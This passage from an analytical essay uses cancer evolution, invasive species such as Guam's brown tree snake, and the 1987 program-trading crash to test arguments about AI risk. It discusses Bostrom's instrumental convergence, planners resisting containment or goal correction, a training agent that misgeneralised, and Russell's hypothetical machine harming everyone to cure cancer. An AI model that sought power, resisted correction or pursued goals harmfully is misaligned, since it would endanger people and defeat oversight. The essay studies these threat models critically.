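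### Counting the processes that fizzled

A common mistake is to choose only disasters and ignore similar processes that ended before doing much harm. Tumours, crashes and riots are easy to remember because they did so much harm, while abnormal cells that die early, price falls that soon end and angry crowds that go home get much less attention.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each 1 percent fall in prices leads to enough selling to cause a further fall of half a percent. The falls get smaller each time and add up to about 2 percent. If the further fall is 1.1 percent, each fall is larger than the one before, and prices collapse unless something intervenes. Both markets have positive feedback. Someone who studied only crashes would find it every time and might conclude that it usually causes a crash, but it could be just as common on ordinary days.

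A forecast therefore needs to count the processes that did not end in disaster along with those that did. If 1,000 processes of some kind began and 10 ended in disaster, the rate was 1 percent, however severe those 10 were. A low rate may still be worrying, because the process may start many times. If each start has an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 starts is about 63 percent.

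People can just as easily make the same mistake in the other direction. Grace's tidy household robot and more or less manageable corporations are both imperfectly goal-directed. The robot would not destroy the world and the corporations have not, but we can't infer from these examples how often such systems do serious damage.

### Treating a process as if it wanted something

People often describe a market as nervous, or a tumour as trying to spread, and such language can change what they expect to happen. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) compared metaphors that describe price movements as actions, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", with metaphors that describe them as the movements of objects, such as "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". Investors who read action metaphors were more likely to expect the trend to continue than investors who read object metaphors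 or a description with no metaphor. Yet daily price movements are close to a random walk, in which today's direction does not predict tomorrow's. Morris and colleagues also found that television commentators used action metaphors more often on days when prices rose, especially when they rose steadily.

Biologists have a more careful version of this habit. They may ask what an animal is "trying" to do because the question helps explain its behaviour, without claiming that it has intentions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that this works only where there is "unity of purpose". Organisms usually have it, because their parts and behaviour generally serve the organism's survival and reproduction. Genes and groups are less reliable examples. *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, a summary of a later paper by Okasha, adds that biologists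 do not typically treat the evolutionary process itself this way.

The mistake also appears in arguments about AI. Some people argue that evolution "wanted" humans to have as many descendants as possible, that humans ended up wanting other things, and that AI systems may likewise fail to want what their training rewards. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it allows imagining a goal for the sake of argument. Imagining a goal is riskier in comparisons with harmful processes. If we think of a tumour as wanting to spread, we add a planner to an example that was supposed to have none. We may also expect the tumour to resist treatment as Carlsmith's planners would resist containment.

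A process without goals can still get past some obstacles. A drug may kill most of a tumour's cells but leave a few resistant ones, which can multiply until the tumour grows back. But this happens only if some cells can survive the drug, whereas a planner could prepare for a treatment it had never encountered.

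## Cancer: shared abilities produced by selection

Tumours are masses of cells that have escaped some of the body's controls on growth. A benign tumour stays where it arose, while the cells of a malignant tumour, or cancer, can invade nearby tissue and travel to other organs. About 20 million people develop cancer each year, according to *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* (Mansur and Greaves, 2023). These cancers start in different organs and carry different mutations, yet their cells tend to end up with the same few abilities, such as surviving when they should die and securing a blood supply. Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals would seek much the same things can't explain this likeness, because cells have no goals.

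### Evolution inside a body

Nowell (1976), in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, explained that a tumour usually starts from one cell, whose descendants then evolve by natural selection. Many cancer researchers have since built on this explanation. Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and tumours have all three. Cells make errors when they copy and divide their chromosomes, and tumour cells make more per division than healthy cells. Daughter cells inherit these errors, some of which affect how often a cell divides or how long it lives.

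The process begins with a change that lets one cell outgrow its neighbours. New variants keep appearing among its descendants, and nearly all of them die because a new change disrupts their metabolism or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant grows faster than the rest of the tumour. It becomes the most common type, and the next successful variant usually arises among its descendants.

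Some of the evidence for a single ancestor comes from women's X chromosomes. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes, and healthy tissue contains a mixture of cells using each. The cells in a tumour typically all use the same one.

Chronic granulocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, shows the later steps. In 85 to 90 percent of typical cases, the cancer cells carry the same rearranged chromosome. When Nowell was writing, patients usually had a mild illness for several years before it entered a fast and fatal phase. By then, cells with further chromosome changes had often taken over. Nowell acknowledged that this correlation does not prove that the new changes made the disease worse.

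A little arithmetic shows how fast a variant can take over. If mutant cells leave a fraction s more descendants per generation than the other cells, then after t generations:

ratio of mutant to other cells = starting ratio × (1 + s)^t

Suppose the mutants start at one in a million. They become as common as the non-mutants when (1 + s)^t reaches a million. With an advantage of 1 percent (s = 0.01), that takes about 1,390 generations, and with an advantage of 10 percent (s = 0.1), about 145.

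Arnal, Ujvari and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary perspective of cancer*, estimate that cancer cells have at most a few decades to evolve, or between a few dozen and a few hundred cell generations. A selective advantage of 1 percent is too small to take a variant from one in a million cells to half the tumour in that time. An advantage of 10 percent would allow three such rises in a row in about 435 generations. This calculation leaves out chance, which can eliminate an advantageous variant while it is still rare.

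### The hallmarks of cancer

In 2000 the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed that most and perhaps all human cancers acquire the same six abilities, which they called hallmarks. As Hanahan and Weinberg (2017), in *Biological hallmarks of cancer*, later put it, cancers may be "different solutions to the same set of challenges". They added two more abilities in 2011. Hanahan proposed another in 2022 and kept it in *Hallmarks of cancer* (2026), a review published in January of that year. The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) explains all nine, which come down to the following:

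| Ability | Healthy tissue | Tumour | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining growth signals | Cells divide in response to temporary signals | Mutations keep the signals on | 2000 |
| Evading growth suppressors | Certain proteins stop damaged or unneeded cells from dividing | Cells lose or disable these proteins | 2000 |
| Resisting cell death | Damaged or misplaced cells take themselves apart, usually within an hour | Cells block the process | 2000 |
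| Dividing without limit | The ends of chromosomes shorten at each division until the cell stops dividing or dies | An enzyme called telomerase usually rebuilds the ends | 2000 |
| Getting a blood supply | New vessels grow for a while, for example to heal a wound | Vessels keep growing, or tumour cells spread along existing ones | 2000 |
| Invading and spreading | Most cells stay in their own tissue | Cells move into nearby tissue, blood or lymph, and a few start new tumours | 2000 |
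| Changing metabolism | Cells get energy in the usual ways | Cells also use substances that neighbouring cells release | 2011 |
| Evading the immune system | Immune cells kill abnormal cells | Cells in and around the tumour suppress immune cells or keep them out | 2011 |
| Changing cell type | Cells mature into one type and mostly stay that way | Cells return to immature states or turn into other types | 2022 |

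The framework also lists conditions that make these abilities easier to acquire, such as unstable chromosomes and inflammation. According to Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers* (2026), the latest version has five of these conditions, seven classes of normal cells that tumours recruit, and two influences from the whole body, ageing and obesity. Hanahan concedes that its "attractive simplicity has arguably become more complicated". The growing list is weaker evidence of a common pattern than the original six abilities, because a longer list is easier to match to any given tumour.

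Not every cancer needs every ability. Leukaemia cells, for example, already live in the blood and bone marrow and may not need new vessels. But Hanahan and Weinberg consider the first five abilities logically necessary for cells that go on multiplying. Whichever organ a cell came from, it will not grow into a large tumour if it responds to signals to stop dividing or to die, reaches its limit on divisions, or starves. Hanahan and Weinberg find the sixth ability, invasion, less intuitive.

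### How closely the abilities match a planner's means

Resistance to cell death helps a line of cancer cells persist, but the individual cells are expendable, so it only superficially resembles self-preservation. Bostrom's pi machine, by contrast, would have a reason to keep itself running. *Revisiting the hallmarks of cancer* (Fouad and Aanei, 2017) notes that cells die constantly in growing tumours, and that tumour cells are probably more sensitive than normal cells to signals that trigger death, since most cancer drugs would otherwise be useless. These deaths may even help the cancer progress, because weaker lines of cells make room for stronger ones.

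The blood supply is a closer match. A tumour cannot grow beyond about 2 or 3 cubic millimetres without new vessels, so almost any solid tumour needs them, just as almost any ambitious project needs resources. But tumours get them without planning. Cells that run short of oxygen switch on an old stress response, which includes chemical signals that make nearby vessels sprout. The cells are responding to a shortage they already have, whereas a planner could stock up for one it expected. The new vessels are twisted and leaky, and blood does not flow through some stretches.

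Cancer has no counterpart to the preservation of goals, one of the main items on Bostrom's list. Evading the immune system does resemble avoiding correction, since both keep a process going when something would otherwise stop it. But immune cells kill abnormal cells rather than reform them, whereas correcting an AI system could mean changing its goal, which is why the pi machine would protect its goal as well as its existence. Tumours, by contrast, have unstable chromosomes that make each generation of cells differ from the last, and the cells that eventually kill a patient may behave very differently from the one that started the disease.

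### The most commonly mutated gene

The hallmarks are broad enough that a reader could fit many things under them, so a single gene provides a stricter check. TP53 carries the instructions for p53, a protein that responds to damage and other stress by stopping a cell from dividing or by making it die. Mansur and Greaves pooled eight studies with 25,709 tumour samples and found mutations in TP53 more often than in any other gene. According to Hanahan and Weinberg, about 40 percent of human cancers have a TP53 mutation. Mansur and Greaves give a figure of 85 to 98 percent for some high-risk cancers that have spread, including one form each of ovarian, oesophageal and lung cancer.

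Cervical cancer is an exception because the virus behind most cases makes a protein that destroys p53, so a mutation in the p53 gene would give the tumour little further advantage. Tumours can therefore converge on the same loss of function by different genetic routes, and counting mutations will miss some of those routes.

A mutation could also be common for reasons other than its usefulness. It might arise unusually often, or merely accompany another change that helps the cell. Mansur and Greaves therefore propose four criteria for convergent selection, and argue that the loss of p53 meets them all:

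1. The change occurs again and again in separate cancers.
2. It gives cells a definable advantage. Cells without working p53 are better at surviving low oxygen and acidity, tolerate damaged chromosomes and renew themselves more freely.
3. It goes with some common condition inside tumours. In several types of cancer, TP53 mutations are more frequent where oxygen is scarcer.
4. When researchers impose that condition in an experiment, cells with the change do better. Cells that lack p53 do outlast others when researchers deprive them of oxygen.

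The fourth criterion matters most, because the first three could hold if low oxygen and TP53 mutations had a common cause. The experiments make it much more likely that low oxygen favours the mutant cells.

Mansur and Greaves also point to three rodent species, living underground or at high altitude, that have evolved changes in TP53 at the same positions as some of the mutations in human cancers. The suggestion that these changes help the animals cope with low oxygen is plausible but lacks experimental support. Mole-rats seem to get little or no cancer, apparently because they have evolved other protections. If the changes do help with low oxygen, the same adaptation can be part of a deadly disease in one setting and harmless in another.

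Not all cancers converge on p53. Testicular seminoma and the main type of childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia consistently keep a normal TP53 gene, although they are malignant and have often spread by the time doctors find them. Both are usually curable. Mansur and Greaves think these cancers evolve under different pressures because they begin in different kinds of developing tissue.

### Resistance without foresight

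Drug resistance is the ability that most resembles a deliberate response, because it appears after doctors treat the tumour and works against the drug they used. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and one in a million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The drug kills all but those 1,000 cells. After 20 doublings, the tumour is back to about a billion cells, and the drug no longer works on any of them.

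Aktipis and Nesse (2013), in *Evolutionary foundations for cancer biology*, compare treating a tumour with drugs to spraying a field with pesticide, which leaves the pests that can withstand it. The more varied a tumour's cells are, the more likely it is that some are resistant before treatment starts. The drug then kills their competitors, which gives them space to grow. Nowell had already warned that tumours could produce variants resistant to whatever treatment a doctor chose, and that drugs and radiation might speed this up by causing further mutations.

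The results can look well designed. When a drug targets one molecule, tumours in different patients tend to become resistant in ways that reflect that target. Mansur and Greaves also cite experiments in which researchers tagged cancer cells with genetic barcodes to follow each cell's descendants, then exposed many separate batches to the same drug. Resistance developed in repeatable ways. The batches could not have copied one another, so the most likely reason is that few mutations protect against a given drug, and the cells that have them outgrow the rest each time.

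Doctors can also exploit this lack of foresight. In adaptive therapy, they give lower doses, and only while the tumour is growing, so that some of the drug-sensitive cells survive. These compete with the resistant cells for space and may hold them back, particularly if resistance slows growth when the drug is absent. In one study, mice with ovarian cancer cells lived longer on this schedule than on the usual high doses. This is only one experiment in mice, but it illustrates a weakness of a process with no common goal, because cells that shared an aim would not hold each other back in this way.

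### Old programs and broken brakes

Tumours seem to gain many abilities in a short time, mostly by reusing ones that normal cells already have. Mansur and Greaves note that essentially all the hallmarks of cancer also occur in normal cells, under tight control. Telomerase keeps stem cells dividing, wounds need new blood vessels, and embryos need cells that can leave one tissue and move through another. Many cancers spread by reactivating that embryonic program. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes malignancy as one of the states potentially present in a cell all along. On that view, a mutation may only tip the cell into that state.

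Arnal and colleagues argue that a few hundred generations can be enough to remove a body's restraints but not to evolve elaborate new behaviour, because it is far easier to break a mechanism by accident than to build one. Most of the mutations that drive a cancer destroy a gene's function or greatly change how much of its product a cell makes. Some researchers have suggested that tumour cells might recognise their close relatives and cooperate or move away accordingly, as some animals and microbes do. Arnal and colleagues consider this very unlikely unless the cells can reactivate some ancient ability, because the animals and microbes had thousands or millions of years to evolve this behaviour.

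Cancer is therefore a much better example of selection releasing existing abilities than of selection creating dangerous ones from nothing. Anyone who applies the comparison to AI has to ask which abilities a system already has and what keeps it from using them.

*Cancer across the tree of life*, a survey of cancer and similar growths in many kinds of organism, treats each hallmark as cheating on one of the rules that let cells live together in a body, such as limiting division, dying when necessary and sharing resources. If this is right, tumours resemble one another partly because bodies have similar rules. That would further limit the comparison, since processes under other restraints might converge on other abilities.

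Critics also question how specific the hallmarks are to cancer. Lazebnik (2010), in *What are the hallmarks of cancer?*, objected that benign tumours share five of the original six, all except invasion and spread. Fouad and Aanei add that even invasion is not unique to cancer. In endometriosis, cells like those that line the womb settle elsewhere and grow into other tissues without becoming malignant. Fouad and Aanei still defend the hallmarks as a way to organise the changes that cells go through, including those that stop at a benign tumour.

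Lazebnik's objection is more damaging to the comparison with AI than to cancer research. A benign tumour's cells multiply, resist death and obtain a blood supply, the abilities that look most like self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. Yet many people live with benign tumours for years, and most cancer deaths depend on the additional ability to invade and spread. So even a process that acquires several of the means on Bostrom's list may stay contained.

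Selection may also explain less than Nowell's account suggests. In tumours with thousands of mutations, most of the mutations don't help the cell and became common because they happened to be in a lineage that was growing anyway. Some established tumours seem to evolve almost neutrally, with no new variant gaining much on the others. Aktipis and Nesse describe a model in which selection for growth-driving mutations matters more early in a tumour's development than later. Arnal and colleagues add that cells may start to spread because their surroundings change, without a new mutation. The case for selection is much stronger for TP53 and drug resistance than for the hallmarks as a group.

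### Whether this is instrumental convergence

Thorstad argues that an agent may find power useful and still have scruples about seizing it. Thorstad also raises a related problem for Turner and colleagues' theorem about shuffled rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers would make a crime the best option. We can infer almost nothing from this about what the person will do, since people do not get their values by shuffling. To predict what an AI system will want, we would likewise need to know how its training shapes it.

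Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of situations. As an example, he takes a case imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on earth tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by such requests, but a model's answer to a question is a weak guide to what it would do with real power.

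Bostrom's argument relies on agents pursuing what would be useful to them, but in tumours selection spreads useful traits without anything pursuing them. A mutation that helps cells survive becomes more common because the surviving cells pass it on. The closest thing a cell has to Thorstad's scruples is machinery such as p53, and selection in a tumour often favours the cells that lose it.

Tumours come to share abilities through what biologists call convergent evolution, the process that gave sharks and dolphins similar shapes. Tumour cells may start out very different, but selection always favours the cells that leave the most descendants. "Instrumental convergence" is the wrong name for this, because Bostrom's thesis is that agents with many different goals would want the same means, and cancer does not support the claim that different goals lead to the same behaviour. It does support the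 claim that when things copy themselves with variations and compete, traits that help them survive and get resources can spread, even if those things have no goals.

### Parts, mechanism and harm

Neither the cells nor the tumour is coherent by the first of the five tests. A cell reacts to chemical signals in fairly regular ways, but it does not make choices that serve a goal. A tumour has little unity of purpose because its cells differ genetically and compete for oxygen and space, although Aktipis and Nesse note that some may also release growth factors that help their neighbours. Cancer is therefore a better comparison for a population of AI systems that copied themselves, varied and competed than for a single system whose goals kept changing.

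The second test has a clear answer, because selection is the main mechanism behind drug resistance and the loss of p53. Positive feedback also contributes. Cells without p53 can survive with damaged chromosomes, so they produce more variants, some of which survive even better. Mansur and Greaves call this enhanced evolvability.

The third test concerns harm, which is total and irreversible for a patient who dies. Cancer shows that a process without a planner can destroy the far more complex system it depends on. But its worldwide toll is the sum of millions of separate cases, which is unlike a catastrophe on the scale of a whole society. Apart from a few contagious cancers in animals, each tumour has to evolve its abilities afresh, and they disappear when the patient dies.

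Most potential cancers also never develop. Bertolaso and Dieli point out that people get cancer less than once in a lifetime on average, even though a body contains trillions of cells that could in theory start one. Healthy tissue often contains patches of mutant cells that selection has favoured but that never become tumours. Many of the networks that control growth have built-in limits, so a single mutation that promotes division may not lead to cancer. The chance that any one cell will cause a fatal disease is minute, and cancer is common only because it has so many chances to start in each body.

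## Invasive species: growth where the usual checks are missing

Unlike a tumour, which has to evolve its harmful abilities afresh in each patient, the brown tree snake needed no new abilities to destroy the forest birds of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific. On Guam it climbed trees at night to hunt, as it does in Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, Indonesia and parts of Australia, where it is native and plenty of birds survive alongside it.

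Ecologists call a species alien if people have moved it outside its natural range, and established if it then maintains a population there without help. An invasive species is usually an established one that spreads and does harm, though some researchers use the term for any that spreads widely.

The snake reached Guam by accident during the Second World War or soon after. At most ten snakes, and possibly only one pregnant female, founded the population, according to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*. By the 1980s their descendants lived in every land habitat on the island. *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals and consequences for management* puts their peak density at more than 50 per hectare. The snakes have also caused power cuts and given young children dangerous bites.

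All of Guam's native forest birds have disappeared from the island or become too rare to fill their former role in the forest. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* mentions one surviving fruit-eating species, the Micronesian starling, in a built-up part of an air force base where people trap the snakes. Three islands within 120 miles of Guam have a similar climate but much healthier bird populations. The loss of birds may also harm the trees, since about 70 percent of the roughly 45 native tree species in Guam's main forest type rely mainly on birds to spread their seeds. Introduced species have partly taken over the role of lost birds in some other places, such as Hawaii, but *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* reports that this has not happened on Guam.

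### Missing enemies and unprepared prey

In a species' native range, predators and diseases kill many of its young, its prey hide or fight back, and competitors eat some of its food. Suppose that for every adult, ten young are born and nine die before they breed. The population stays level. If only eight die in a new place, the population doubles every generation, even if the animals behave just as they did before. Ten founders would then have more than 10,000 descendants in the tenth generation.

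According to the enemy release hypothesis, the best-known version of this idea, species do well abroad because they leave their natural enemies behind. The hypothesis began with the ecologist Charles Elton. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (2026) adds that plants with fewer enemies may put less into defence and more into growth. A direct test is to keep natural enemies away from a plant both at home and abroad. If the hypothesis is right, the plant should benefit more at home, where its enemies were holding it back. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum* notes that few researchers have run this test.

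The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* reviewed 248 tests, of which 105 supported the hypothesis, 101 went against it and 42 gave inconsistent results. Tests that compared a species at home and abroad tended to support it. Tests that compared invasive aliens with harmless ones, or aliens with natives, more often went against it. So species may well lose enemies when they move, but we can't reliably predict from this which of them will become destructive.

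Invasive species can also meet new enemies. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release dominates the relation* describes an invasive spider whose response to a native predator was due more to inexperience than to freedom from enemies. On Guam, the native prey were the inexperienced ones. The island had no native tree-climbing snake, so its birds had evolved no defences against one and the invading snake had no similar rival. The birds' lack of defences probably explains more of what happened there than the snake's lack of enemies.

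### How fast an invasion spreads

Random wandering covers distance slowly because most of the steps cancel out. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, imagined a wingless beetle that typically moved about a yard a minute in a random direction. After six months it would be about 500 yards from where it started, and it would need a million such seasons to get 290 miles away.

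Reproduction changes this. Let a population start at one point and grow at a rate r, while its members move at random. The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly they scatter. After a time t:

number of animals = e^(rt)

share of them farther than R from the start = e^(−R²/4Dt)

Multiplying these gives the expected number of animals beyond the distance R. The edge of the population is roughly where that number falls to one, which happens when rt = R²/4Dt. Solving for R gives:

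R = 2√(rD) × t

The front therefore advances at a constant speed of 2√(rD). Animals that happen to end up beyond the edge breed there, and their young start from the new position, so the population spreads even though no animal is heading outwards. It can advance in every direction at once, unlike Grace's two drivers, who keep swapping seats and make little progress.

Skellam tested the idea on the muskrat, a North American rodent that people released near Prague in 1905. If the front moves at a constant speed, the square root of the occupied area should grow by the same amount each year, and it roughly did. Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, gives growth rates of 0.2 to 1.1 per year and diffusion coefficients of 51 to 230 square kilometres per year. The lowest values give a predicted speed of 2√(0.2 × 51), or about 6.4 kilometres a year, and the highest give about 31.8. The measured speeds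 ranged from 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres a year. Sharov considers this a good match, although the slowest front moved at a seventh of the lowest predicted speed.

The formula fails when something carries a few individuals a long way. Skellam worked out how far acorns must have travelled for oaks to spread 600 miles through Britain after the last ice age. Even if each oak had nine million mature offspring, far more than is realistic, the typical acorn would have had to land half a mile from its parent. Skellam concluded that animals such as rooks must have moved them. Ships and aircraft now carry many other species. Brown tree snakes from Guam have turned up as far away as Spain, and the United States spends several million dollars a year searching cargo for them. The formula would also predict the spread of AI systems poorly, because people can copy software to another continent in seconds.

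### The chytrid fungus

The snake harmed one island, but *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, has done damage on several continents. It probably came from Asia, and trade helped it spread. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked the disease it causes to declines in at least 501 species, or 6.5 percent of all known amphibians, though they attributed the decline of one of these species to a related fungus. Of the 501, 90 were extinct in the wild or presumed to be, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. Only 60 showed any sign of recovery.

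This parasite can wipe out a rare frog species without dying out itself, because it infects many other species, some of which carry it and survive. It can also persist in the environment.

The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not discover the fungus until 1998, so most of the evidence is retrospective. Lambert and colleagues (2020) could not reconstruct how Scheele and colleagues had graded the evidence for each species. More than half of the grades changed, and many species dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. One survey of expert opinion was the only reference for 21 species that supposedly had stronger evidence. Even among the 23 species with the highest grade, Lambert and colleagues could not clearly confirm the grade for more than three-quarters.

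Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment*, called this reanalysis narrow and stood by their figure of at least 501 species. The critics have the stronger argument about the exact count, because other researchers should be able to reproduce a grade from the published data. But the critics also wrote that the disease has "irrefutably harmed amphibians", and a few solid cases are enough to show that such harm can happen.

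The number of extinctions is uncertain too. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) reports only 37 documented amphibian extinctions from all causes by 2022. The gap exists partly because a species must meet strict requirements before assessors declare it extinct. The two most recent of these extinctions followed rapid declines linked to the fungus. Some missing species may still be alive. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports DNA traces of a Brazilian frog that nobody had found for over 40 years.

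### Most introductions do little harm

The broadest totals come from *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a report by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. It lists more than 37,000 established alien species. Invasive species contributed to 60 percent of recorded extinctions worldwide and were the only cause of 16 percent. They cost more than $423 billion in 2019, and the annual cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970.

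Researchers have documented harm from only about 3,500 of the 37,000 established alien species, a little under a tenth. The share ranges from 6 percent of plants to 22 percent of invertebrates, according to IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*. At least 218 species, about 0.6 percent of the total, have wiped out a native species in at least one place. Many other introduced species never become established.

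According to a rule of thumb called the tens rule, about one in ten introduced species becomes established, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so roughly one introduction in a hundred produces a pest. The rule came from British data, and its exact figures have not held up well. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026) cites an analysis by Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek that found no empirical support for the rule and proposed 25 percent instead for plants and invertebrates. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. If those totals are comparable, the share of established plants that become invasive is well above a tenth.

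Time is one reason the figures vary. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, followed up 7,866 ornamental plants that people had grown in Hawaii since 1840. Their totals break down like this:

| Plants in Hawaii | Number | Established | Weeds | Officially noxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced more than 80 years ago | 815 | 31% | 11% | 3% |
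| Introduced later | 7,051 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All | 7,866 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The older plants may have been hardier, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the newer ones have not had time to spread. Roy and colleagues note that some species stay scarce for a long time and then take off, for example after a competitor disappears. Counting too early therefore makes introductions look safer than they are. Leaving out failed introductions has the opposite effect, and *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that failures mostly go unrecorded.

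Species are also more likely to establish themselves when people try harder to introduce them. Insects released to control weeds establish themselves 61 percent of the time, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because people release them in large numbers. AI developers also work hard to make their systems succeed in new settings, so those systems may fail less often than garden plants do.

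Disasters like Guam's are atypical by all of these estimates, so anyone who argues from the snake to AI also has to consider how many AI systems have entered unfamiliar settings without doing serious damage. Still, people record about 200 new alien species a year, and if a tenth of them are harmful, that adds 20 harmful species every year.

### The same organism in a different place

A snake is more coherent than a cancer cell because its behaviour generally serves its own survival and reproduction. The snake population has no common goal, and the snakes gain nothing from the extinction of the birds they eat. The closest AI counterpart would be many agents with consistent habits in an unfamiliar setting.

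An invasive population grows through positive feedback, since more animals produce more young. A species can overrun a new place without natural selection, though selection may act on it later. The same feedback exists in the snake's native range, where other animals and a limited food supply keep its numbers down, so the harm on Guam came from a mismatch between the organism and the place. The fungus fits this pattern less well. Scheele and colleagues found no reported amphibian declines in Asia, its likely origin, but scientists know less about amphibians there, and some strains of the fungus are deadlier than others. Studying the snake only in Australia would have given little warning of what it would do on Guam. Similarly, an AI system's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in a very different one.

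Extinction is irreversible, so some of this harm is worse than its monetary cost suggests. An invader's numbers sometimes collapse after a boom, but that does not bring back extinct species. According to *Towards the genetic control of invasive species*, even birds that survive elsewhere cannot return to Guam's forests while the snake remains. Losses short of extinction are sometimes reversible. In *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, a 15-year study in California's Sierra Nevada, researchers moved frogs from populations that had evolved some resistance to the fungus to re-establish populations elsewhere. Reintroduction has gone worse for Tanzania's Kihansi spray toad, which survived only in captivity after the fungus reached its gorge. Conservationists released 1,000 toads there in 2022, and 98 percent of them died.

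These cases show that a process without a planner can do permanent damage on several continents, which a single tumour cannot do, but they do not amount to a catastrophe for human society. Islands account for 90 percent of the extinctions that researchers attribute mainly to invasive species. The fungus did most harm to amphibians with small ranges, perhaps because species with large ranges also lived in some places that did not suit the fungus. Humans live in almost every climate on earth, so the extinction of species with small ranges is weak evidence about the chance of human extinction.

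## Market crashes: feedback among trading programs in 1987 and 2010

The brown tree snake took about four decades to destroy the forest birds of Guam. Trading programs have done great damage in hours or minutes. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by about 20 percent. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Most of that fall reversed within half an hour. On both days, trading programs sold because prices had fallen or trading had picked up, and their sales helped push prices down further.

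### Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage

Portfolio insurance was a way for large investors to limit their losses. A fund that used it held a mixture of shares and cash, and a computer model calculated how much of each to hold at different share prices. The fund sold shares when prices fell and bought them when prices rose.

In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $90 million. It holds shares worth five times the amount it has above this floor, so it starts with $50 million in shares and $50 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $5 million and is only $5 million above its floor. It should now have $25 million in shares but has $45 million, so it sells $20 million. After another fall of 10 percent, it sells $10 million more. This works as long as somebody will buy the shares at about the current price, which is a safe assumption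 for one fund but not for many funds that follow the same rule.

Most portfolio insurers sold stock-index futures instead of shares. The value of these contracts, which trade in Chicago, follows an index such as the S&P 500. The Federal Reserve economist Mark Carlson explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007) that futures were cheaper to trade and that many insurers had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

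Another kind of program trading, index arbitrage, linked the futures in Chicago to the shares in New York. The two have to be worth the same when a futures contract expires. If futures are cheaper than the shares, an arbitrageur can therefore buy futures, sell shares and keep the difference. This normally keeps the two markets in line, but it also meant that a fall in one spread to the other:

1. Share prices fall.
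2. The insurers' models call for a smaller holding of shares, so the insurers sell futures.
3. Futures become cheaper than the shares.
4. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares.
5. Share prices fall further, and the insurers sell again.

A week before the 1987 crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

### The crash of October 1987

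The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for financing company takeovers. By Friday evening the S&P 500 had lost more than 9 percent in a week. The insurers had not yet sold as much as their models required. Other traders guessed that the remaining sales were coming and tried to sell first.

On Monday morning there were so many sell orders that many of the New York dealers responsible for particular shares did not open trading in them. At 10 o'clock, shares in 95 of the S&P 500 companies, which made up 30 percent of the index's value, were still not trading. The index was calculated from their old prices and so looked too high, while futures opened on time and fell. Arbitrageurs saw a large gap between the two and sold shares at whatever price they could get, which was much lower than they expected. They bought futures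 to cover themselves, and prices rose for a while.

Following their models, the insurers then sold more, this time shares as well as futures. One large institution sold $1.1 billion of shares in 13 instalments. By the end of the day, the main share indexes had fallen 18 to 23 percent, and S&P 500 futures had fallen 29 percent.

The Brady Commission, a presidential task force that investigated the crash, estimated how much of Monday's selling came from portfolio insurers. The economist Robert Shiller quotes its figures in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988). In New York, three insurers made just under $2 billion of the sales, out of a total of just under $21 billion. In Chicago, insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40 percent of the volume excluding floor traders who dealt for themselves. The commission concluded that this mechanical selling,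 and the prospect of more, encouraged other institutions to sell, and that their sales led the insurers to sell more.

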